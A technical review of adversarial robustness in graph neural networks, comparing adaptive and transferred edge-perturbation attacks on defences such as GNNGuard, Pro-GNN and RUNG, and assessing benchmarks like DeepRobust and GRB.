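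| Setting | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted evasion | strongest available attack on the GCN at each budget | FGA and PGD |
| Untargeted poisoning | strongest available attack on the GCN at each budget | evasion perturbations, Metattack and Meta-PGD |
| Targeted evasion | Nettack | Nettack, FGA, PGD and greedy brute force |
| Targeted poisoning | Nettack | evasion perturbations |

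In the untargeted settings, the adaptive and non-adaptive attackers could each choose from several methods, which makes the non-adaptive attack slightly stronger than those in most papers. In the targeted settings, the non-adaptive attacker had only Nettack, while the adaptive attacker had four methods, of which brute force was usually the best. Some of the adaptive attack's extra damage may therefore come from a better search rather than from knowledge of the defence. Targeted poisoning was the least thoroughly tested setting, because the attacker only reused perturbations found for evasion.

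Many of the defences did badly with their published settings. To avoid dismissing them for that reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose new settings that made them more robust to the adaptive attacks without changing their accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the GCN in the same way. Otherwise, a defence could beat the GCN merely through better settings.

### A score that covers all budgets

For each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, including attacks made for other models and attacks with smaller budgets. If changing 2% of the edges lowers accuracy to 76% and the best attack at 3% only lowers it to 77%, they record 76% for both budgets, because an attacker who may change 3% of the edges can stop at 2%.

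For untargeted attacks, they summarised this curve with the RAUC, the area under it up to the point where the model does no better than a network that ignores the graph. If a defence loses a lot of accuracy on the clean graph, its curve starts lower, which reduces its score.

An invented example shows how a loss in this score relates to a loss in accuracy. Suppose a defended model is 84% accurate on the clean graph, a network that doesn't use the graph is 64% accurate, and both curves below are straight lines.

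| | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at which accuracy falls to 64% | 10% | 6% |
| Area above 64% | ½ × 20 × 10 = 100 | ½ × 20 × 6 = 60 |
| Accuracy at a budget of 2.5% | 79.0% | 75.7% |

The score falls by 40%, but accuracy at a budget of 2.5% differs by only 3.3 percentage points. At a budget of 6%, the difference is 8 points.

The score for targeted attacks needs no cut-off, because these attacks changed the prediction for almost every target within the largest budget. It is the area under the curve showing the share of targets still classified correctly.

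### Six steps to an adaptive attack

An attack with full knowledge of a defence can still be weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore describe a procedure for designing a strong one:

1. Work out how the defence operates. One that filters edges before training needs a different attack from one that adds terms to the training loss.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. Try perturbations made for a similar model, or a search that needs no gradients, such as greedy brute force.
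3. Attack the defence with gradients. Start with FGA, which is quick enough for trying out ideas, and move on to PGD. For poisoning, differentiate through the training with Metattack or Meta-PGD.
4. Repair the gradients. Some defences contain steps that have no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces these steps or leaves them out during the search.
5. Choose a loss that rises when the attack gets better.
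6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the number of steps and the learning rate. Metattack, for example, was sometimes weaker with the popular Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent.

The fourth step matters most for defences with a threshold. If a filter removes every edge whose similarity is below 0.1, strengthening such an edge slightly doesn't change the model's output, so the edge's gradient is zero. The attacker then can't tell a useless edge from a useful one. Switching the filter off during the search gives every edge a gradient. The researcher must switch it on again before measuring the damage, or the result will be for a different model.

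The fifth step addresses the same weakness of cross-entropy as GraD does, which is that the loss rewards the attacker for making wrong predictions more wrong. One remedy is to apply the hyperbolic tangent to the margin $m$, the score of the true class minus that of the best wrong class. The attacker then minimises

$$\sum_v \tanh(m_v), \qquad \frac{d}{dm}\tanh(m) = 1 - \tanh^2(m).$$

The slope is 1 for a node on the boundary and about 0.07 for a node with a margin of 2 or −2, so the attack concentrates on nodes that are still near the boundary.

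### Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN was one of the harder defences to attack. It alternates between training a GCN and adjusting the graph's edge weights. Besides the usual classification loss, it uses penalties that keep the adjusted graph close to the input graph and favour few edges, a low rank and similar features at linked nodes. The penalty for rank is the nuclear norm, the sum of the adjacency matrix's singular values.

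Mujkanovic and colleagues first attacked a trained Pro-GNN with PGD and reused the perturbation for poisoning. The attack depended on the random seed until they used several auxiliary models. When they computed gradients through training, they left out the nuclear norm because it isn't differentiable.

PGD also sometimes got stuck at a perturbation that did little harm. Starting it several times from random points could fix this. Meta-PGD needed to start from the GCN's perturbation. Attacking Pro-GNN successfully required all of these changes together.

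A researcher who had stopped after the first PGD attack could have truthfully reported that Pro-GNN withstood an attack with full access to the model. One failed attack of this kind is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the researcher doesn't describe any attempts to improve the attack.

### The overall loss

The adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40% on average compared with the non-adaptive ones, averaged over the RAUC for untargeted attacks and the corresponding area for targeted ones. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

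Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that the original papers overstated robustness by roughly 40%. Their experiments don't measure this directly, because they compare their own adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on retuned defences instead of repeating the original papers' tests. The original overstatement may have been larger, since their non-adaptive attack was stronger than usual and the retuning favoured the defences.

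The next table gives the RAUC (in per cent) on Cora-ML for untargeted attacks fitted to each model and for attacks transferred from the tuned GCN. A higher RAUC means a more robust model.

| Model | Evasion, attack from the GCN | Evasion, own attack | Poisoning, attack from the GCN | Poisoning, own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 21 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 31 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| SVD-GCN | 28 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
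| Pro-GNN | 27 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| RGCN | 28 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GNNGuard | 39 | 15 | 26 | 10 |
| GRAND | 36 | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 40 | 29 | 18 | 12 |

Every defence scored higher than the GCN under attacks transferred from the GCN. When each defence was attacked directly, only Soft-Median-GDC, GRAND and RGCN still scored higher than the GCN under evasion, with RGCN ahead by one point, and only GRAND did under poisoning.

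These transferred attacks come from the tuned GCN, whereas the 40% figure is based on attacks from an untuned one, so the two comparisons differ slightly. The seven defences in the table lose an average of 43% of their score under evasion and 44% under poisoning. Without SVD-GCN, which nearly collapsed, the averages are still 35% and 36%, so that one result doesn't account for most of the loss.

The poisoning column slightly overstates the GCN's robustness, because the GCN was the only model damaged more by an attack made for another model than by the attack made for it. Under the attack made for Pro-GNN, it scored 10, the same as Jaccard-GCN, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. Differences of one or two points are too small to rank the models by, especially after rounding, but the table contains no evidence that these three defences are more robust to poisoning than a well-tuned GCN.

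Across both networks and all budgets, almost half of the defences were less robust than the GCN under untargeted attack, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. Most defences also gave little or no gain under targeted attack. The number of changes needed to make a model misclassify one target usually grew in proportion to the target's number of links.

An attacker could cause some of this loss without access to the victim. When the attacker poisoned the graph, GNNGuard scored 26 under the attack from the GCN, 15 under the attack from Pro-GNN and 10 under the attack on GNNGuard itself. An attacker who had only the data but chose Pro-GNN as the surrogate would therefore have caused most of the extra damage beyond that of the GCN attack. For evasion, the attack from Pro-GNN lowered GNNGuard's score only from 39 to 38, so the loss depended on attacking GNNGuard itself.

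### Results by defence

#### SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN

SVD-GCN, which trains on a low-rank copy of the graph, did worst. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell to 24% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of the edges (about 127). Under evasion with a 5% budget, it fell to 9%, below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among Cora-ML's seven classes. SVD-GCN was also far less accurate than a plain GCN, which shows that a defence can add a weakness.

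Jaccard-GCN, which deletes edges between papers that share too few words, lost about half its score and ended slightly below the GCN under evasion attacks.

#### GNNGuard

GNNGuard also relies on similarity, but measures it inside the model. In each layer it computes

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}$$

for linked nodes $u$ and $v$, where $h_u$ is the list of values that the layer receives for node $u$. It gives more weight to edges with a high $s_{uv}$ and drops those with a low one. To keep the weights from changing abruptly, it combines each layer's values with those of the layer before.

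In the table, GNNGuard has the highest score of all models under poisoning transferred from the GCN, but one of the lowest when attacked directly. Its loss of about 62% in both settings is second only to SVD-GCN's. Ranking the models by the transferred attack would have put GNNGuard first for the setting it was designed for.

Two years earlier, in the published reviews of *GNNGuard* (2020), one reviewer had summarised its results as an average improvement of 15.3% over existing defences. Another had objected that an adaptive attacker often breaks such defences easily, and suggested two ways to test this. The first was to add a term to Metattack that favours edges between similar nodes, and the second was to compute the meta-gradient through a GCN that includes GNNGuard's edge weights.

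GNNGuard's developers tried the first suggestion. With 20% of the edges in Cora changed, their defended model was 71.4% accurate, compared with 65.3% for the undefended one. GNNGuard held up against an attack that its developers called adaptive, then lost most of its score under stronger ones. The tests used different networks and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a bonus for similar nodes only helps the attack avoid the filter, while a gradient through the defended model also indicates which of the remaining edges do the most harm.

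#### RGCN

*Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, 2019) represents each node in the hidden layers by a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed vector. The idea is that an attack will increase the variance at the affected nodes. When the model averages over neighbours, it gives less weight to those with high variance, which should stop the damage from spreading.

In its original tests, RGCN was substantially more accurate than other GCNs on three graphs. When attacked directly on Cora-ML, it scored within one point of the tuned GCN for both evasion and poisoning. An attacker can include RGCN's variances in the gradient like any other part of the model, and may then find edges that mislead the model without raising the variances much, although the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

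#### GRAND

GRAND changes the training. It makes several copies of the feature matrix, sets some features to zero at random in each, and spreads the rest over the graph:

$$\bar{X} = AX + A^2X + \cdots$$

An ordinary network then classifies the nodes from $\bar{X}$, and training penalises differences between its predictions for different copies. This should keep the model from relying too heavily on any one feature or neighbour.

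GRAND was one of the few defences that kept an advantage over the GCN, but the advantage was smaller than its original results suggested. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora-ML. Most defences had been developed on these two graphs, so their results on other graphs could be worse.

#### Soft-Median-GDC

Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over a node's neighbours with an approximate median. If three neighbours have the values 1, 2 and 3, both the mean and the median are 2. Adding a neighbour with the value 30 raises the mean to 9 but the median only to 2.5. The true median depends on sorting the values, so the model uses a smooth version of sorting that gradients can pass through.

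This defence had the highest score for evasion, 29 against the GCN's 21. Its original paper was one of the few to include direct attacks, which may be why its robustness had been less overstated. The new attacks still lowered the earlier estimate.

Three of the four researchers who made this comparison also helped to develop Soft-Median-GDC, so an independent check is useful. In the direct evasion attacks by Hou and colleagues described earlier, the closely related SoftMedian was also well ahead of a GCN, while GRAND was slightly ahead and RGCN and Jaccard-GCN were slightly behind. The order is much the same, so it is unlikely that Soft-Median-GDC came out ahead only because its developers attacked it less vigorously.

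#### Accuracy on the clean graph

Models with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to have higher RAUC scores. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness to edge changes doesn't reduce accuracy, although it often appears to for images. But the correlation is partly a result of how RAUC is calculated, because its curve starts at the clean accuracy. If one model starts two points higher than another and both lose accuracy at the same rate, the first will score higher even though both are equally sensitive to attack.

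### The cost of attacking a defence

The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took Mujkanovic and colleagues about half an hour, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days. They found the effort for the other defences hard to quantify because they reused many adjustments they had developed along the way. Most experiments needed only a few hours on a consumer graphics card (a GTX 1080 Ti), but those with Pro-GNN and GRAND probably needed several days of computing.

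These times are for specialists who already had a collection of attack methods, and they cover a first version, not the tuned attack behind the final results. Someone new to the subject would need longer. But a few days is little time compared with the work of developing and publishing a defence. Its developers also know from the start how it works, which the attackers had to learn.

### Limits of the results

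The two main graphs are small citation networks in which linked papers usually share a subject. The choice was limited because most of the defences can't handle much larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran one adaptive attack on a network of about 170,000 papers, but they compared all seven defences only on graphs with fewer than 2,500 nodes.

The main attacks change only edges. Six of the seven original papers don't discuss changes to features, so the attacks match what most of the defences are claimed to withstand. An attacker who can also edit features has more options, particularly against GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, which use the features, or values computed from them, to assess edges.

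Excluding adversarial training leaves a larger gap, since ten of the 49 defences use some form of robust training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) later examined this approach. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of its findings, that a model trained on the whole clean graph can achieve perfect robustness to later changes by memorising that graph. This can make adversarial training look more effective than it is. *EvA* therefore tests models on graphs that include nodes absent from training.

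The evasion tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues also use models trained on the clean graph. The errors their attacks caused are real, but some of the remaining robustness could come from models memorizing parts of that graph. The poisoning results don't have this problem, because the operator never sees the clean graph.

Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and stronger searches have since appeared. EvA uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. It ranks candidate sets of edge changes by the victim model's remaining accuracy, combines parts of the best sets, alters some edges at random, and repeats. Because it tests each set as a whole, it can find changes that do little harm separately but a lot in combination. It also needs no substitute for steps that lack useful gradients.

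Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, and that it kept improving with a larger population, while the leading gradient-based attack gained little from extra computation. A similar improvement against the seven defences would lower their scores further. The leads of GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC over the GCN could then shrink, or grow if the GCN lost more accuracy than they did.

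## Do shared benchmarks and stored attacked graphs correct the overstatement?

Designing an attack for a single defence can take days, so researchers often use shared tools instead. Software libraries provide common attack code, stored graphs provide common altered data, and benchmarks add common rules and a ranking. These tools make results easier to compare, but they make them less optimistic only if the perturbations suit the defence under test, and most shared perturbations were generated using an undefended GCN.

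### DeepRobust's ready-made graphs

In 2020, *DeepRobust* offered nine graph attacks, including Nettack, Metattack and PGD, and four graph defences: adversarial training, Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and RGCN. It also supplies pre-attacked graphs, so a user can test a defence without running an attack. DeepRobust's *Graph Dataset* lists attacked versions of Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs and Pubmed. In one series, Metattack changed 5% to 25% of the edges. In the other, Nettack made one to five changes per target node.

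The stored graphs come from the original code for the two attacks. These attacks usually use a linearised GCN as the surrogate, so the graphs were almost certainly perturbed to attack that undefended model. Yet DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples* tells users to test a model's robustness by loading one of them.

All the graphs in both series use one random split of the nodes. Users have to load the same split, because the attacker's surrogate was trained on that split's training labels. DeepRobust refers users to the Pro-GNN paper for the accuracy of other models on the same graphs, so they can compare a new defence with older ones without rerunning the older ones. But results on one split can't show how much a defence's score depends on which nodes have labels.

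DeepRobust has a second, older set of Metattack graphs with 5% of the edges changed, which its developers made with the library's own version of the attack. Two papers that both report "Metattack, 5%, from DeepRobust" may therefore have used different graphs.

The Nettack series is also a mild test, because it makes few changes to well-connected nodes, which are the hardest to mislead. According to a discussion on GitHub (2021), the targets are the test nodes with more than ten links or, on Pubmed, a tenth of those nodes (186 of 1,860). Under the budget in the original Nettack experiments, such a node would have received at least 13 changes, but the stored graphs contain at most five for each target.

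### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, argued that researchers had tested attacks and defences on tiny graphs, with different splits and limits, and under unrealistic assumptions. Their benchmark (GRB) has five networks with between 2,680 and 659,574 nodes, and a public leaderboard for each. The main rules are:

- The operator trains the victim on a clean graph that doesn't contain the test nodes, and the attack comes afterwards.
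- The attacker sees the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes, but not the victim or its defence. It may query the victim a limited number of times.
- The attacker either changes a limited share of the edges or injects a limited number of new nodes, with limits on their links and features.
- The operator may use any defence but has no advance knowledge of the changes.

Zheng and colleagues call this setting black-box, but apart from the queries, it matches the definition of gray-box used here. They chose it because they believe most deployed models are already trained and their operators keep them secret.

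They also objected to the usual poisoning tests, in which the altered graph must look like the original. An operator who has the original can train on it, and one who doesn't can't make the comparison. This is a good argument against limits that require such a comparison, but a weaker one against testing poisoning at all, because a fraudster can plant accounts before training, leaving the operator without a clean graph at any point.

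Keeping the test nodes out of training prevents a defence from memorising the genuine nodes and treating any others as injected. Zheng and colleagues observed that this was possible in an earlier competition, where the operator had the test nodes' features and links during training.

#### One surrogate for every attack

Of the 12 attacks in GRB, those that need a surrogate all use a plain GCN, because attacks computed on a GCN "can generally achieve better performance" across victims. But the surrogate that works best on average can be a poor choice against a particular defence. Zheng and colleagues encouraged others to study the effect of different surrogates.

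A model's score depends mostly on the attacks that hurt it most. If $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$ are its accuracies in order, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}.$$

With five attacks and the clean graph, $n=6$ and the lowest accuracy gets 67% of the weight. This weighting is better than a plain average, which a developer could raise by adding weak attacks. But even the lowest accuracy comes from a test that includes only attacks not tailored to the defence.

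The table gives the accuracy of four models on GRB's largest network, a citation graph. The attacker injects up to 1,500 nodes. TDGIA places the injected nodes near existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable, then optimises the injected nodes' features.

| Model | Clean | Random nodes | PGD from a GCN | TDGIA from a GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 68.0 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 56.6 |
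| GAT with layer normalisation | 68.5 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 59.7 |
| RGCN | 65.9 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 62.0 |
| GAT with adversarial training | 67.9 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 67.7 |

GAT with adversarial training ranked first and lost almost no accuracy. Three of the four attacks computed on the GCN damaged the GAT less than nodes with random features did, and left it slightly more accurate than it was with no attack. The model may be very robust, since its training included attacks computed on the model itself. But optimised attacks that do less harm than random ones are clearly a poor fit for the victim, so we can't tell from these results what a better-fitted attack would do.

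Zheng and colleagues recognise that a defence is unlikely to stay secret. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should be secure even if an opponent knows how it works, and conclude that a good defence should stay partly robust against an attacker who knows about it. Yet GRB's rules exclude such an attacker, and the benchmark instead runs many attacks against each of many defences.

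Researchers can add new attacks to the leaderboards, which could correct a defence's inflated score. But the scoring gives them little reason to design an attack against a single defence, because an attack's score gives the most weight to the defences that withstand it best. Suppose ten defences each keep 65% accuracy, and a new attack lowers one of them to 20% without affecting the others. The attack's score improves by only 0.3 points, although the broken defence would drop far down the ranking of defences.

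The software is more flexible than the leaderboards. In one example, Zheng and colleagues train a GCN and then run TDGIA on that same model. A researcher could try this with a defended model.

### A larger comparison in 2026

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* covers targeted attacks, poisoning, and networks whose linked nodes often belong to different classes, all of which GRB leaves out. It reports about 453,000 training runs on six networks. The seven attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and a simple baseline. The attacked models include four undefended ones and either eight or nine defended ones (the abstract and the main text give different numbers).

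The study kept many more conditions constant than earlier work did. The researchers ran every model three times on each of the same five splits. They tuned all surrogates and victims on clean validation data, choosing from the same ranges of settings, and gave each attack the same budgets of one to five changes.

These choices affected the results considerably. Tuning the victim changed SGA's misclassification rate on GIN, an undefended model, by an average of 15.27% under poisoning. Tuned victims were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on Pubmed.

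Newer attacks often did no better than old ones. In poisoning tests on undefended models in the three small citation networks, Nettack ranked first and FGA second. Both date from 2018, and both beat GOttack, from 2025. FGA ranked first on the two networks where linked nodes often differ in class, and Nettack did badly there. The study doesn't give a single figure for how wrong earlier rankings were, but its results show that an attack's rank depends heavily on the network, the budget and the victim.

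#### The attacks still used fixed surrogates

Each attack used the same type of surrogate against every victim, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture. PR-BCD, which saves memory by optimising a random block of node pairs at a time, used a GCN surrogate. It beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings when the victim was also a GCN. But in evasion tests on the other three undefended models, which differ more from its surrogate, it did not beat even FGA.

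The baseline L¹D-RND, a further check, picks nodes by their degree and features, without using gradients or a surrogate. The table gives the percentage of targets that the victim misclassified after each attack poisoned the graph with one change.

| Network | Victim | L¹D-RND | Nettack | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 15.5 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| | GNNGuard | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 16.3 | 36.4 | 34.3 |
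| | GNNGuard | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 9.7 | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| | GNNGuard | 6.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The optimised attacks did about 2 to 3.5 times as much damage as the baseline against the GCN, but that advantage disappeared against GNNGuard, where the remaining differences were within the variation between runs. Across three defended models on these networks, the baseline was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings.

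*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* treats this as a reason to doubt the progress of attack research, but poor transfer explains it at least as well. Optimising an attack against an undefended surrogate clearly helps when the victim is also undefended, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit once a defence discards the edges the attack chose.

The ranking of defences needs the same caution, even though it comes from a much larger and fairer comparison. GNNGuard came first on the small citation networks, with average misclassification rates of 5.0% under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning for one change, and GRAND came second. But in earlier work, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked GNNGuard directly and found it no more robust to poisoning than a tuned GCN. Those attacks were untargeted and had larger budgets, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

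The success measure can also mislead. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and no attack changed any prediction. A model that ignores the graph is immune to edge changes, but it also loses any accuracy the edges could have added. The measure leaves out this loss because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. RAUC, which compares a defence with a network that ignores the graph, would show it.

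The researchers also ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD, computed on the victim, and found only marginal differences from the version computed on a GCN. This seems to favour fixed surrogates, but running an existing attack on a defended model may not be enough to break the defence, as the first attempts on Pro-GNN showed.

The study excludes attacks designed to defeat each defence's core mechanism, because in practice neither side knows the other's strategy. That is reasonable for a study of uninformed attackers, but it means the results describe how defences fare against attacks built on these particular surrogates and give little information about the defences' worst-case robustness.

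### Stored graphs from eight different models

Mujkanovic and colleagues released the altered graphs from their experiments for others to use as a "bare minimum robustness unit test". Unlike DeepRobust's collection, theirs contains perturbations designed for seven defences as well as for a GCN. The perturbations designed for Pro-GNN transferred well to other models.

To use it for poisoning, a researcher trains the new defence on each altered graph and records the lowest accuracy for each budget. For evasion, the researcher trains the defence once on the clean graph and then tests it on the altered ones. If $C$ is the collection for one budget, the result is

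$$U(f) = \min_{G' \in C} \mathrm{Acc}_f(G'),$$

which can't be lower than the defence's worst-case accuracy, because every graph in $C$ is within the budget.

Suppose a paper claims that a defence keeps at least 75% accuracy whichever 5% of the edges an attacker changes. If the defence scores 79%, 77% and 71% on three stored attacked graphs, the third disproves the claim, and nobody needs to design a new attack. Even if all three scores were at least 75%, a graph outside the collection could still disprove it.

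Passing a test on stored attacked graphs can be weak evidence of robustness. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, SVD-GCN would partly pass if it were new and tested on the collection without the graphs made for it, even though an attack designed for it defeats it almost completely. A new defence with an equally unusual weakness could pass in the same way.

The test is also less decisive for claims that compare a defence with a GCN. The collection includes attacks designed for the GCN but none designed for the new defence, so a lead over the GCN may still come from the attacks transferring poorly to the defence. If the defence does worse than the GCN on these graphs, that removes the evidence for an improvement, but it doesn't strictly prove that the defence is less robust, because an undiscovered attack might hurt the GCN more.

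### What a benchmark can't fix in advance

Shared splits prevent researchers from choosing a favourable one, common tuning rules prevent comparison with a badly configured GCN, and common budgets ensure that each defence faces the same number of changes. The 2026 results show that these details can reorder a ranking, so they are worth standardising. But equal budgets don't make an attack equally suited to every victim. Repeating a transferred attack over more splits estimates accuracy under that attack more precisely, but it doesn't correct the overstatement of robustness.

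A larger and more varied collection of stored graphs can reduce the overstatement, since each added graph either lowers a defence's measured accuracy or leaves it unchanged. But the collection can't include a perturbation designed for a defence that doesn't exist yet.

Published graphs may also become less useful over time. A developer can try several filters or thresholds, keep the one that does best on the stored graphs, and report that result without intending to mislead. A defence that recognised and reversed exactly the stored changes would pass perfectly but protect against nothing else. GRB's rule that the operator does not know the changes in advance is hard to enforce once those changes are public, and Zheng and colleagues publish their generated attacks so that others can reproduce the results. Keeping some graphs private would make this tuning harder, but those graphs would still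 predate the defence and could miss its particular weakness.

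## How do later defences and graph transformers fare under attacks fitted to them?

The evidence on models newer than the stored graphs comes mainly from researchers who attacked those models directly. At least one newer defence, RUNG, keeps a clear lead over a plain GCN under a direct attack, although the lead looks roughly twice as large under a transferred attack.

### RUNG

In the $\ell_1$ models, a single edge added between very different nodes does limited harm, but the harm accumulates as the attacker adds more. RUNG, the defence by Hou and colleagues, addresses this weakness by giving such edges no weight.

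Suppose a node's own value is 0 and the attacker links it to nodes whose values are fixed at 10. The model gives the node the value $f$ that minimises $f^2$ plus the penalties on those edges. The table shows the resulting values of $f$.

| Penalty on a difference $y$ | 1 added edge | 2 added edges | 4 added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, $y^2$ | 5 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Absolute, $y$ ($\ell_1$ models) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
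| RUNG, $\gamma = 3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hou and colleagues call this drift estimation bias. RUNG avoids it here because the added edges are beyond its threshold $\gamma$.

An ordinary network first computes starting values $F^{(0)}$ from the features. RUNG then applies ten layers of the form

$$F^{(k+1)} = \big(\mathrm{diag}(q)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\Big[(W\odot\hat{A})F^{(k)} + \lambda F^{(0)}\Big], \qquad W_{ij} = \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{2y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big),$$

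where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, $y_{ij}$ is the current difference between nodes $i$ and $j$ after scaling for their degrees, and $q$ adds up each node's edge weights to keep the result on the right scale. With $\gamma=3$, an edge has a weight of 0.83 at a difference of 0.5, 0.08 at a difference of 2, and zero from 3 upwards. The term with $F^{(0)}$ keeps each node close to what its own features suggest.

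RUNG is more robust when its ordinary network is kept separate from the averaging. A GCN transforms the values between averaging steps, so two nodes that look very different in the first layer may look alike in the second, and the edge between them then regains its weight. When Hou and colleagues built RUNG's rule into a GCN, its accuracy on Cora-ML under a direct attack on 10% of the edges was 71.0%, compared with 75.7% for standard RUNG.

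For Cora-ML, the next table compares evasion attacks computed on a GCN with those computed on each victim. RUNG-$\ell_1$ is RUNG with the absolute penalty. A network that ignores the graph scores 65.0% at every budget.

| Model | Clean | 5%, from GCN | 5%, direct | 20%, from GCN | 20%, direct | 40%, from GCN | 40%, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
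| SoftMedian | 85.0 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| TWIRLS | 84.2 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| RUNG-$\ell_1$ | 85.8 | 82.3 | 78.4 | 75.1 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 65.1 |

At a budget of 5%, RUNG's lead over the GCN is 7.7 points under the transferred attack and 3.6 under the direct one. Its lead over SoftMedian shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.3. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG clearly outperforms older defences only at larger budgets. When the attacker changes 40% of the edges, RUNG does no better than a network that doesn't use the graph, but every other model in the table does worse.

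On Citeseer, the transferred attack lowered RUNG's accuracy only from 74.3% to 74.1% when it changed 40% of the edges. A direct attack with the same budget lowered it to 65.3%, below the 67.7% of a network that ignores the graph.

RUNG's advantage is largest when the attacker concentrates on one node. When a direct attack on Cora-ML could change up to twice as many links as the target had, RUNG still classified 69.3% of the targets correctly, compared with 8.7% for SoftMedian and none for the GCN. The second-best graph model, at 40.7%, was a version of TWIRLS that also has a cut-off. Ordinary TWIRLS scored 12.0%, which suggests that the cut-off provides much of the protection. Five other recent defences (GARNET, HANG, NoisyGNN, EvenNet and GraphCON) each classified less than 10% correctly. The tables of transferred attacks leave these five out, so it is unclear how much a transfer test would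 have overstated their robustness.

RUNG also did well on a citation network of about 170,000 papers. With 10% of the edges changed, it was 61.2% accurate, compared with 50.1% for SoftMedian and 41.8% for the GCN. It was less successful against injected nodes. Adding 100 nodes to Citeseer lowered its accuracy from 75.7% to 51.1%, although the GCN fell to 28.1%.

Two features of the tests may favour RUNG. Hou and colleagues chose its settings to give the most robustness for a loss of less than one point of clean accuracy, while the other defences kept the settings from their original papers. They also attacked RUNG directly with PGD, without using a substitute for the cut-off when computing gradients. An edge between nodes that differ by more than the threshold therefore has a gradient of zero. This is accurate while the nodes stay that far apart, but an attacker might make them more alike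 through other changes and then link them, and PGD would struggle to find such a combination. No attack transferred from another model beat the direct attack on RUNG, so the direct attack wasn't obviously broken. A search that needs no gradients, such as EvA, would be a stronger check.

### Adversarial training and its evaluation

RUNG gets its robustness from its architecture. Adversarial training instead tries to teach a model to withstand attacks, by solving

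$$\min_\theta \max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_v, c_v\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one node. In practice, the researcher attacks the current model, trains it for a step on the altered graph, then attacks it again.

Early results on graphs looked encouraging, but, as mentioned earlier, a model could look robust in the usual test by memorising the clean graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* illustrates this with a trivial defence that stores the clean graph during training and classifies that copy, whatever graph it is given later. This defence would be no use for nodes added after training.

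Real models did something similar through self-training. The researcher trains an ordinary model on the clean graph, then uses its predictions as pseudo-labels to train the final model on all nodes. The final model thus learns the ordinary model's clean-graph predictions for the test nodes. On Cora, with a PGD attack on 10% of the edges, self-training accounted for most of the gain that Xu and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made a GCN less robust.

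Another experiment took this to its extreme with GPRGNN, a model that learns how much to use neighbours at each distance:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\Big).$$

Here $H$ holds class scores that an ordinary network computes from each node's features, and $\gamma_k$ is the learned weight for step $k$. If $\gamma_0$ is the only nonzero weight, the model does not use the graph. After self-training and adversarial training with a budget of 100% of the edges, GPRGNN kept almost the same accuracy on Cora however many edges the attacker changed. It had learned to rely on the features and had memorised each node's pseudo-label.

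The first fix is to keep the validation and test nodes out of the training graph, so that memorising that graph no longer helps. The second is to train models that can adapt how they use edges. GPRGNN can learn values of $\gamma_k$ that make added edges less harmful, whereas a GCN's averaging rule is fixed, so training can adjust only the weights around it.

A third change is a new attack, LR-BCD, which limits the edge changes at each node as well as the total. With only a total limit, a budget of 5% on Cora-ML is enough to replace all the edges of dozens of nodes, and a model trained against such attacks may learn to ignore edges altogether.

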